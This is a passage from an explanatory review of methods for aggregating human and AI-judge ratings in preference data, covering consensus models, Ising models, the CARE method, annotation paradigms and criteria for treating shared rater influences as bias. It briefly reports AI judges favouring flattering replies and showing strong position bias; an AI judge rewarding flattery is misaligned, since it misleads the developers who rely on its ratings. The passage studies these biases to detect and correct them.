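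The warning does not show why there are two patterns. The three raters might share another set of beliefs, or they might all be skimming. The test also cannot detect a bias that everyone shares. On the length panel, where any two raters match on 82% of the pairs, the corrected rate is 0.64 and everyone's competence is 0.8. A single pattern explains all the agreement, so the panel passes. This is the right result for an anthropologist studying what these raters favour, but a developer who wants accurate answers cannot treat it as evidence of accuracy.

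### Several answer keys

Anders and Batchelder (2012), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for Multiple Consensus Truths*, let each person belong to one of several groups, each with its own answer key. With two keys, nobody on the panel of ten counts as a bad rater. The seven and the three each match their own group's key perfectly, and each of the 40 split pairs has two correct answers. We would want this result if the three prefer brevity. But if they are careless, the model treats their shortcut as a second set of correct answers, and if they are pharmacists, it gives the seven's misconception about drugs the same standing as the facts.

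*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) addresses crowdsourcing tasks that have several reasonable answers, around which workers form groups. Its model estimates worker reliability and task clarity from the sizes of these groups, without assuming that each task has one correct answer. It rates a worker as reliable if they often give the same answer as many others, and a task as clear if most workers answer it the same way.

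On the panel of ten, each of the seven is in a group of ten on 60 pairs and a group of seven on 40, so their average group size is 8.8. The average for the three is 7.2. This gap is much smaller than the gap between 100% and 60% in Dawid–Skene, but the three still score lower because there are fewer of them.

*Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a model that separates subjectivity from difficulty as reasons for a divided vote. In the model, each group of workers has its own correct answer to each question, and a worker gives that answer with a probability that depends on the question's difficulty. On hard questions, a six-to-four split may fall between different workers each time. If the same workers disagree on question after question, the model attributes the split to different subjective truths. One proposed use is to find highly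 subjective questions and remove them from tasks that are supposed to be objective. This would need care with preference data, since it could remove the items on which raters' values differ.

These models address a limitation that developers of other methods acknowledge. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) covers tasks as varied as free text and tree structures, but assumes that all valid answers lie around a single correct one. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation, since a sentence can have several correct translations, and proposes clusters of annotations as a remedy. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also argues for modelling perspectives separately, and groups annotators by how much they agree. The paper notes that agreement in GoEmotions, a collection of emotion labels, is only 0.27, where 0 is chance. In HateXplain,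 a hate-speech dataset, it is 0.46. Evidence of groups has to come from the same people repeatedly agreeing with each other, because random error can also cause low agreement.

A bias that affects only some raters can look like a school of thought. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose flattering replies far more often than people did. A clustering method given both kinds of rater might well group the AI judges together and treat their bias toward flattery as a difference in values. If every rater has the same bias, there is only one group, so these models have nothing to separate.

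### Letting judges make the same mistakes

Another approach keeps one true label per item but drops the assumption that raters err independently. Balasubramanian and colleagues use Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts influence their neighbours. Let *J*_j be 1 if judge *j* votes for label 1 and 0 if the judge votes for label 0. For each true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

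exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum runs over every pair of judges. The number *h*_j reflects how inclined judge *j* is to vote 1. The coupling *W*_jk is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to vote 1 together, and negative if they tend not to. When all couplings are zero, the votes are independent for a given label, as in Dawid–Skene.

In the simpler version, the couplings are the same whichever label is true. The pair terms then cancel when we compare the two labels, and the best rule is again a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant judges. In the fuller version, the couplings depend on the true label, so the pattern of agreement among judges is also evidence of which label is true.

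Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges and two equally common labels. Judge 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1. A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges err independently puts the probability of label 1 at about 97%. The correct figure is about 4%. Judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1, and when they do and judge 1 votes 0, label 0 is 25 times as likely as label 1. The rule doesn't account for this because it evaluates each vote separately.

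They also prove that adding judges does not always help. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of a very large panel votes 1 when the true label is 0. When the true label is 1, 93% vote 1 on four items in five, but only 7% do on the rest. Each judge is right 70% of the time on label 0 and about 76% of the time on label 1. The independent rule still gets one in five of the label 1 items wrong, however large the panel, because it treats a 7% vote as overwhelming evidence for label 0. A rule based only on the size of the majority, whichever label it favors, gets almost every item right.

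The theorem gives that rule the model's true parameters. In practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same unlabelled votes, by repeating the same two kinds of step as in Dawid–Skene with some approximations. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown when this estimation leads to the right rule. They did test it with six AI judges, and found these accuracies:

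| Task | Label-dependent Ising | Shared-coupling Ising | Weighted vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Is a summary correct? | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

The gains are substantial, but they mean different things in different rows. The incorrect summaries contained deliberately introduced factual errors, so the reference for that task has a factual basis. In the toxicity task, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it toxic. The researchers deliberately drew half of the comments from those that 25% to 75% of annotators had marked toxic. The model therefore became better at predicting the majority's judgment, often when a large minority disagreed.

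For the panel of ten, allowing for dependence takes away the seven's advantage in numbers but does not show who is right. Take the extreme case where the model treats the seven as one voter and the three as another. Two voters who agree on 60% of the pairs could have any of these accuracies:

- the seven 100% and the three 60%
- the seven 60% and the three 100%
- both about 72%, with independent errors

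All of these predict the same votes. Under Dawid–Skene, the independence assumption determined which one to accept. Without that assumption, we need another way to choose between them, such as a few items with known answers. The Ising model also can't represent a second answer key. If the three raters prefer brevity, it still returns one label for each split pair.

### How CARE separates quality from bias

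*CARE* (confounder-aware aggregation for reliable evaluation; Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) directly models the shared influences on AI judges' scores. It assumes that the scores depend on a latent quality factor and one or more latent confounders, such as a preference for longer responses. The method infers these unobserved factors from the pattern of scores.

The method starts from the precision matrix of the scores, which shows how strongly each pair of judges is linked once the scores of all the other judges are taken into account. CARE splits this matrix, Θ, into two parts:

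Θ = S − L.

The matrix *S* is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. It holds direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. The matrix *L* has low rank, which means that a few underlying factors account for all its entries. It holds the influences that reach many judges at once. To find the two parts, CARE minimises

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖∗).

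The first term measures how badly the split fits the data. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *S*, so keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. Keeping ‖L‖∗ small limits the number and strength of the factors in *L*. The analyst sets γ and τ, which control the weight of these penalties.

For continuous scores, a version called CARE-SVD then breaks *L* into factors. Each factor has a loading for every judge, which measures how strongly the factor affects that judge. CARE-SVD picks one factor to represent quality and weights the judges by their loadings on it.

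For yes-or-no labels and preferences, CARE-Tensor uses *S* to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them. It then analyses how scores from all three groups vary together. In the simplest case, this recovers the judges' average scores in four hidden states: high or low quality, with or without the confounder. The method uses these averages to calculate how likely each response is to be high quality.

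Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks with panels of small AI judges. On the six that use numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error of any method tried, between 6.5% and 26.8% below majority vote. The largest reduction was on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated AI responses, where majority vote had an error of 0.851 and CARE-SVD had 0.623. Averaging the judges' scores gave an error of 0.686 there, so CARE-SVD improved on averaging by about 9%.

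One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method on five of the other six benchmarks, but the two could differ widely. On SHP, a collection of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, while CARE-SVD was right 54.3% of the time, the worst result of any method.

The benchmarks measure how closely a method's scores match existing ratings. UltraFeedback's reference scores combine ratings by people with ratings by GPT-4, a language model. If GPT-4 and the panel of AI judges both favour long responses, a method that keeps this bias could score well. CARE aims to work without labels but needs some in practice. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of the data and chose the penalty settings that performed best on it.

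Other tests used deliberately wrong answers. When the "answer" to a question was only the words "Thought process:", majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. When it was only the word "Solution", majority vote accepted it 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37%. Zhao and colleagues also used an existing dataset in which other researchers had added emojis or fake citations to responses without changing their meaning. CARE-SVD's scores changed less than those of any other method. Emojis shifted them by 0.375 points, compared with 0.506 for a plain average. These results are good evidence that CARE can reduce some shared biases.

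### Which factor is called quality

Under CARE's assumptions, enough data would determine the factor loadings, except for the order of the factors and the sign of each one. Someone still has to decide which factor represents quality. By default, CARE uses the one that explains the most shared variation, assuming that quality affects all judges while confounders are weaker or affect only a few.

Suppose ten AI judges have the following loadings, which are invented for illustration. A factor's strength is the sum of its squared loadings.

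| | Loading on length | Loading on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each of seven judges | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each of three judges | 0 | 0.8 |
| Strength of the factor | 4.48 | 1.92 |

CARE's input is these numbers without the column headings. The first factor, length, is stronger, so the default rule treats it as quality and accuracy as a confounder. The seven judges who follow length get all the weight. If we swapped the headings, so that seven judges followed accuracy and three followed length, the numbers would be identical and choosing the stronger factor would be correct.

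The final rating can even fall when an accurate judge gives a higher score. Zhao and colleagues sometimes use a weighting rule that subtracts the other factors from the chosen one, which helps when they overlap. With these loadings, and both factors pointing up, the rule would give each of the seven judges a weight of about 1.7 and each of the three accurate judges about −1.1.

CARE-Tensor can fail in the same way, because it also uses the strongest factor to identify which hidden states are high quality. If that factor is length, those will be the states in which responses are long.

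Zhao and colleagues checked the default rule by treating each factor in turn as quality. The strongest factor gave the lowest error on all six scoring benchmarks, but it was the only sizeable factor on two of them, so only the other four really tested the rule. In another test, they added two simple programs, one of them sensitive to length, to a panel of ten AI judges and two people. CARE put the length program's influence mainly in the second factor, as intended. But only one other judge loaded heavily on that factor, so length was unlikely to dominate.

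The two people in that test had loadings of about 0.34 on the quality factor, while four of the AI judges had loadings between 0.66 and 0.80. This could be because the people were noisier raters, or because "quality" included something those AI judges share with each other but not with people.

Zhao and colleagues simulated a case in which a confounder dominates. Of every 12 judge features, eight responded only to the confounder, three only to quality and one to both. As the confounder grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler methods fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of the judges and used a small labelled sample to identify which states meant high quality.

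They suggest two other ways to choose the factor when the default is doubtful. One is to prefer a factor with balanced loadings, meaning one that affects many competent judges to a similar degree, over one that a few judges dominate. This would rule out factors that reflect a quirk of one or two models. In the invented example, it would choose length again, because length affects seven judges equally and accuracy affects only three. A bias that all the judges learned from similar training data would look even more balanced. It is also unclear which judges are competent without known answers.

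The other way is to collect human ratings for a small set of items, known as anchors, and choose the factor that best matches those ratings. In the invented example, this could select accuracy even though it is the weaker factor. The anchors serve as a trusted set, so their ratings have to come from people who can check the answers. Hurried raters who also judge by length would lead to the wrong choice. Even with careful raters, if the longer response in every anchor pair is also the more accurate one, both factors will match the ratings and the anchors can't be used to choose between them.

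Even with good anchors, CARE picks out one factor as quality and treats the rest as interference. To help interpret these other factors, Zhao and colleagues compare them with visible features of the text. In one set of peer reviews, a confounder correlated with length at 0.49. In a dataset of safety preferences, the strongest such correlation was only 0.12. They do not claim that these correlations explain what caused the factors. If CARE were applied to human raters who differ over brevity or warmth, that difference could appear as one of these other factors, and CARE would remove it from the final score as if it were a bias.

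### What each method calls the truth

The table sets out the choice each method makes and a case in which that choice fails.

| Method | What it calls the truth | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Seven raters share a misconception and three know better |
| Dawid–Skene | The hidden label that best explains the votes if raters err separately | The same case, with the three also scored as 60% accurate |
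| Cultural consensus, one key | The group's shared answers, correct by definition | A developer wants accuracy, but the whole group goes by length |
| Several keys or schools of thought | Each group's own answers | Three careless raters use the same shortcut and count as a viewpoint |
| Ising models | One hidden label, after allowing for judges who vote together | Three raters prefer brevity, and the model still returns one answer |
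| CARE with its default rule | The strongest factor shared by the judges | Length influences the judges more than accuracy does |

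## Deciding which shared influences count as errors

Every aggregation method relies on someone to choose a target, meaning what the ratings are for. A liking for longer responses can be an error under one target and a real preference under another, so the developer has to choose the target before asking whether an influence is a bias.

This holds even for presentation order, which looks like the most obvious error. Suppose a website always lists two answers in the same order, and its operators want to predict which one visitors will click. If visitors favour the top answer, ignoring position would make the prediction less accurate.

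### Enforcing a standard or recording views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief written into the project's guidelines. A social media company needs this when it trains a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. Either can be right for a given use, but a project that never chooses between them gets data that neither reflect a single standard nor record a clear range of opinion.

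To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, with different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
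| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. An objective-sounding question was not enough to make people apply a common standard. A developer who asks for "the more helpful response" and adds a one-line definition has probably collected personal opinions without meaning to.

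The choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation also changes what a result means. Röttger and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. They treat this as an insight into what annotators believe when the annotation is descriptive, and as a bias that better prompts can reduce but not eliminate when it is prescriptive.

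Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks a related question about training from human feedback (RLHF): why should a developer defer to raters at all? Coyne gives three possible answers:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for.
- **Evidence.** Raters tell the designers something they don't know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks.
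- **Authority.** Raters represent the public, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

The team behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. One criterion for rejecting candidate raters was agreement with the team less than 75% of the time. That filter makes sense for extending the team's judgment, but it would invalidate a survey of public opinion.

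Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining votes. "Helpfulness", for example, mixes correctness with verbosity. If raters score the two separately, a liking for long answers can count as an error in the correctness scores and as a preference in the verbosity scores.

### Relevance to the stated target

The simplest criterion is that an influence is an error if it changes ratings but is irrelevant to the stated target. Its main advantage is that other people can check it. If the target is "the response with fewer factual errors", anyone can judge whether headings or jargon are relevant. People who think the target is wrong can also say so.

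But stating a target does not justify it. A developer who dislikes long answers could make brevity the target, and every vote for a longer answer would then count as an error. If the target is instead "whatever raters choose", no vote can be wrong. Both targets contain a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot infer such assumptions from behaviour.

Using "what people want" as the target is also difficult because AI systems may change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so the system helps to generate the signals that developers then optimise. For example, a rater might like bullet points because chatbots have used them for years. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recommends treating preferences as evidence of people's values, norms and reasons rather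 than as the target itself. On this view, a vote for a longer answer may show that the rater values thoroughness, which would not justify rewarding padding.

### Invariance to features everyone calls irrelevant

Another criterion is whether a verdict changes when only an irrelevant feature changes. Suppose a rater picks response A when A comes first and response B when B comes first, and agrees that order should not matter. These verdicts conflict by the rater's own standard, and we can see this without knowing which response is better.

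The conflict does not show which verdict to keep. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, illustrate this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

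Infante and colleagues accept that mistakes are easier to identify in some cases. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Ratings of accuracy are similar, since facts can show which rating was wrong. Ratings of tone are more like the mug example, which has no such objective ranking.

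*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) defends a cautious way to handle such conflicts, developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. An analyst first discards only clear mistakes, such as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids a mince pie because they falsely believe it contains meat. One option then counts as better only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choice changes with circumstances, the analyst leaves the two options unranked. For the rater who follows presentation order, this would mean recording no preference between A and B.

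Invariance also covers only a few influences, because there are very few features that people agree are irrelevant. It misses shared misconceptions, since raters who are all wrong about a drug will give the same wrong verdict whichever response they see first.

### Whether informed raters disown the influence

Suppose a rater learns that the expert-sounding response contains the same information as the plain one. The rater may feel misled and change their vote, or may say they enjoy technical language. This criterion treats the influence as an error only in the first case, so the rater still decides what they want.

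Developers have good reasons not to take the original vote at face value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that preferences may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to poor circumstances). Raters may also be unaware of a trade-off. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that many people ask for AI that simulates a human, while other research has found that making a model warmer lowers its accuracy. A rater who picks the warmer response without knowing this has not decided that warmth is worth the loss of accuracy. Developers who accept votes without examining what shaped them preserve the effects of ignorance and manipulation.

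The opposing worry is that developers will introduce their own values and treat them as information. Economists call the preferences someone would have without ignorance or error "purified", and philosophers call them "laundered". Infante and colleagues object that this idea assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell. They cite a study in which workers choosing snacks for the following week were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Hunger today is a poor reason for a choice about next week, but it doesn't show that a worker who chose a Mars bar made a mistake and truly preferred an apple. An analyst who assumes that it does may be relying on their own view of healthy eating.

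Thoma poses a dilemma about purified preferences. If they are supposed to exist in people's minds already, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must also have a consistent set, which is implausible. If they are what people would want under better conditions, they may not reflect what those people care about now. For example, someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but we can't infer from that whether an ignorant person wants to.

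*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* explains that stricter tests for which desires count can deal with adaptive preferences, but also make it easier to override what people actually want. In *Respect for what?*, Grill takes the middle position that we should respect both people's choices and their preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* argues that calling a choice flawed requires some standard of correctness, and that purified preferences should not be that standard. For accuracy ratings, the facts already provide a standard, so the dispute matters mainly when ratings are meant to measure what raters want.

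Developers can also inform the raters and ask again, which economists often cannot do, rather than imagine what an informed rater would say. The information should be a checkable fact about the pair, such as "both responses make the same claims", not the developer's opinion of the pair.

Even accurate context can change ratings without clearly correcting them. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. The participants seem to have considered the consequences for the wearer, and it isn't obvious that they were wrong to.

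### Whether knowledge best explains the agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks when an outsider who cannot check a claim may infer that it is true because experts agree on it. Miller argues that knowledge has to be the best explanation of their agreement, which means ruling out three other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment. Misleading evidence or a shared bias may have led them to the wrong conclusion. Or they may have agreed for some purpose other than finding the truth. For example, in 1956 leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

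Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree:

- The people who agree use the same basic terms and standards of evidence, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
- Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion.
- The group is socially diverse, including in any interests that might sway its members.

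To show why diversity is a separate condition, Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. We then learn that tobacco companies helped fund all of the studies, and the industry's influence becomes a better explanation for the consensus than knowledge.

This criterion is appealing for preference data because it depends on more than the number of votes. Ten AI judges built on the same model may be no more diverse than one.

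Most rating panels would do badly, however. The philosopher Steve Fuller distinguishes a consensus that a group reaches by shared standards from an accidental one, in which each person has their own reasons. His standard example of the second is a random group of survey respondents, who may not understand the question the same way. Miller agrees that such a consensus cannot be based on knowledge. Raters who work alone and enter only a vote are in much the same position, and their votes give an analyst no evidence to compare. Shared guidelines and written reasons would help with both problems.

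Even a diverse group can share a mistake, because different biases can push people in the same direction. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Miller lists several independent influences that sustained the error. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies made money from long-term antacid treatment.

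Some philosophers would drop the diversity condition. Miller's later survey, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports Jacob Stegenga's view that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with them.

The criterion is also easy to misuse on questions of value. Agreement that fails Miller's conditions is weak evidence of a fact, but that failure does not make a shared value mistaken. For example, ten people who like warm replies don't need independent evidence to know that they like them.

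### Whether the raters have standing

Some questions have no answer independent of what people think, and on others reasonable people persistently disagree. For such questions, it matters who has standing, meaning a recognised claim to decide. Coyne argues that being hired does not in itself give a single rater authority. A group can gain it by being a random or representative sample of the public, provided the developer has agreed to be bound by the result.

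Coyne would let companies decide matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral, because the product and its reputation are theirs. Coyne would leave political controversies to a representative group, including whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether the model should refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy.

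This criterion helps keep value choices from passing as corrections. A company that wants short answers may train its model to give them even if raters like long ones, but it should describe this as its house style, not as removing a bias. The criterion also fits disputes that more information is unlikely to settle. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that people were divided over guardrails because they had different views of unfiltered "truth" and acceptable harm, a tension the study calls moral, not empirical.

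However, people with standing can still be wrong. A perfectly representative group can be wrong about a drug dose, and its majority can treat a minority unfairly. Fleisig and colleagues note that people differ in how well informed they are and in how much a model's behavior affects them. They place rating tasks on a spectrum from democratic to expert-driven, and count lived experience as a form of expertise. Someone still has to decide where each task falls on that spectrum, and others can dispute their standing to do so.

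### The case for preserving variation

Perspectivists argue that differences between raters are often information that datasets should keep. Fleisig and colleagues trace the habit of discarding these differences partly to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". In statistics, it means a departure from the true value, and in ordinary speech it often means prejudice. If a project treats the panel's average as the truth, a rater far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But that rater may belong to the community in question and understand the text better than the rest, in which case the average may reflect prejudice instead.

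*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that variation in human labels reflects the plurality of human values, and that preserving it is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), whether or not it improves a model. It excludes plain errors, such as misclicks and misread instructions. Where a system has to give a single answer, the paper suggests keeping the other views on record, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions.

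One reply is that many systems need consistent behaviour. A moderation model that applied a different policy to each post would be useless to the company that Röttger and colleagues describe. Another is that someone must still decide which variation is legitimate. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, give the example of a painting of a bird, which raters might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They recommend stating such limits openly for hate speech, where the limits are much harder to draw. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that separating real variation from error is difficult in practice. Their argument is strongest when the target is what people value, and it gives little reason to preserve a range of opinions on factual questions such as the correct dose of a drug.

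Disagreement about facts is worth keeping for a different reason. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement can help people find the truth. People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and are less likely to make the same errors. Those who disagree have to give reasons and look for evidence. Disagreement among well-informed people is also a reason for everyone to be less confident.

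In one of their examples, an evaluator knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with an AI output, so she sees that the output creates a privacy risk. Her colleagues miss the risk, so a majority vote would discard her judgment, which is the most useful on the panel.

Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diversity to help most when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on knowledge of a particular situation, and to make little difference to routine work. They do not claim that every dissenting view is worth keeping, and they warn against treating membership of a group as expertise. In their view, people gain an informed standpoint on oppression by critically examining it with others, so recruiting more raters from a demographic group may not be enough. They suggest working with community leaders and advocacy groups.

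Most of these benefits depend on people exchanging reasons, which isolated voting prevents. A developer can at least ask dissenting raters to explain their votes. The evaluator would then describe the privacy risk, and another dissenter might turn out to have misread the task.

### Four cases

The criteria are easier to compare on particular cases. Each case below has a stated target, because relevance gives no verdict without one.

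**Presentation order.** Suppose raters are asked to judge accuracy but favour whichever response they see first. Order has no bearing on accuracy, reversing it reverses their verdicts, and most raters would presumably disown its influence. If they all saw the same order, it also explains their agreement better than knowledge does. Standing doesn't matter here, because nobody is proposing order as a standard.

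**Response length.** Raters favour longer responses, and the target is again accuracy. The influence is an error wherever length is unrelated to accuracy, and agreement among raters who could not check the facts is poor evidence that they knew them. But the invariance test is inconclusive, because people disagree about whether length is irrelevant. Some informed raters would disown the influence, and others would say they like detail. If the target were style, liking longer responses would be a real preference, though on Coyne's view the company would be allowed to overrule it.

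**A minority dialect rated as toxic.** Raters mark harmless messages in African American English as toxic, though the labels are meant to measure violations of a written policy against insults and threats. Dialect has no bearing on whether a message violates that policy. A panel with few people who know the dialect also fails Miller's diversity condition, and its members may agree because they are unfamiliar with the dialect.

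The other criteria are less decisive. Invariance depends on who "everyone" is, because a rater who considers the dialect itself offensive will not call it irrelevant. Fleisig and colleagues report that telling annotators about an author's likely race or dialect changes their judgments, which suggests that some would disown the influence. Those who wouldn't may be acting on a real attitude, which would be a finding in a survey of attitudes, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how a policy treats other people's speech.

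**Advice on assisted dying.** A user asks whether the law should allow terminally ill people to choose an assisted death. One response gives more weight to the patient's right to decide, and the other to the risk of pressure on vulnerable people. Nearly all the raters share a religious or moral outlook and choose the same response. The target is what the public would want an assistant to say.

A moral outlook is relevant to this target, few people would dispute that, and most raters would stand by their outlook. Their agreement is still not evidence that they have found a moral fact. In a survey, Miller observes that leaders of the world's orthodox religions all reject homosexuality despite their deep doctrinal differences, and that this accidental agreement does not support treating the view as knowledge. Separately, the raters hold a real value, but they lack the standing to settle the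 question for the public unless they represent it.

| Criterion | Presentation order | Response length | Dialect rated as toxic | Assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the target | Error | Error if unrelated to accuracy | Error | Relevant |
| Invariance | Error | No clear verdict | Depends on who counts as "everyone" | No verdict |
| Informed raters disown it | Error | Raters differ | Error for some raters | Real value |
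| Knowledge explains the agreement | No | Doubtful if raters could not check | Doubtful if few know the dialect | No, but this does not make it an error |
| Raters have standing | Not at issue | Not over facts; style is the company's choice | Not by themselves | Only if they represent the public |

Presentation order is an error under every criterion that applies to it, so correcting for it is uncontroversial. In the other columns, the criteria conflict mostly because they test different things. Whether raters would disown an influence depends on what they want, while standing concerns whether their wants should decide the matter. For example, the panel can sincerely hold a value about assisted dying that is still the wrong basis for a model that serves everyone.

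When the criteria conflict, it makes sense to start with the target and then separate the factual parts of the question from the rest. Whether assisted dying is legal in a particular country should be decided by checking the law, whatever the panel prefers. Knowledge is the right test of agreement on such factual points, while standing should carry more weight on the moral part. Invariance and informed raters' reactions are useful evidence for both parts, but neither is a basis for choosing the target.

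### How strong the case for a correction should be

A developer will often remain unsure whether an influence is an error. How sure they need to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the influence is an error, *V* the cost of removing a real preference, and *E* the cost of leaving an error in place. Correcting has an expected cost of (1 − p)V, and leaving the ratings alone has an expected cost of pE. Correcting is therefore better when

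p > V / (V + E).

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the developer should correct once an error is more likely than not. Some invented costs show how far this threshold can move:

- For presentation order, little of value is lost by removing the influence. If leaving an error is 19 times as costly as removing a preference, a 5% chance of error is enough.
- For the dialect case, leaving an error means that a platform removes harmless messages from people who already face prejudice. Correcting too far means that it misses some real abuse. If the first cost is three times the second, the threshold is 25%.
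- For assisted dying, removing a real moral view may be much worse than leaving a mistaken one. If it is nine times as costly, the developer should be at least 90% sure.

Treating a shared influence as an error should usually require stronger evidence when the target is what people want. This fits the approach Thoma defends, in which analysts discard only clear mistakes. When the target is accuracy, weaker evidence can be enough, because correcting a rating does not override anyone's wishes about what is being measured.

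Developers can sometimes gather more information before deciding whether to correct a shared influence. Suppose the probability *p* that the influence is an error is 0.6, and either mistake would mean a loss of 10. The expected loss is 4 from correcting and 6 from doing nothing. Asking the raters for their reasons is better than both if it would settle the matter with a loss of 2.

The calculation requires a value for *p*, which the votes alone cannot supply, and estimates of *V* and *E*, which are themselves value judgments. A company may see little harm in deleting a minority's preference, because most of the harm falls on the minority. Coyne suggests that for conflicts between values, too, we should ask whether designers, evidence or a representative group should decide. The same question applies to estimates of *V* and *E*, especially when the people who would bear the harm had no part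 in the ratings.

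## Testing whether agreement comes from a shared bias

A developer who has chosen a target may still suspect that the raters agree because of a shared bias. The developer can test this by editing the responses, comparing votes with trusted labels, bringing in raters who know something the original raters don't, or asking raters to predict each other's answers. It makes sense to try these tests in that order. Edits take little work and show which features move the votes, and trusted labels show whether the raters' agreement is accurate. Better-informed raters can help where nobody has trusted labels. Predictions are useful only for some factual questions.

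### Changing one feature at a time

The developer copies a response, changes one feature of the copy, such as its length or confidence, and has raters choose between the two. Raters who ignore the feature should pick the edited copy about half the time. Suppose the raters pick it in 130 of 200 pairs, or 65%. If they were ignoring the feature, the figure would fall between about 43% and 57% in 95% of such experiments, so the feature very probably influenced them.

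An average does not show how many raters the feature influenced. If raters choose the edited copy 60% of the time, each may lean slightly towards it, or one in five may always choose it while the rest have no preference. Telling these apart requires enough votes from each rater to estimate their shifts separately.

Presentation order is the easiest feature to test, because the developer only has to swap the two responses. Hossain and colleagues compared the accuracy of each of their ten AI judges when the better response came first and when it came second. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for every judge. A small Mistral model was right 96.7% of the time in one position and 26.5% in the other. But some judges favoured the first position and others the second, so order affected every judge but didn't push them all in the same direction.

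Those were small models, but newer ones have the problem too. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI judges can tell an original machine-learning experiment from a flawed version of it. Judges sometimes identified the original when the pair was shown in one order but not the other. Even when a judge was right in both orders, the order often changed its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning, which a test that records only the final verdict would miss. This pattern was strongest in Anthropic's Opus models and much weaker in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

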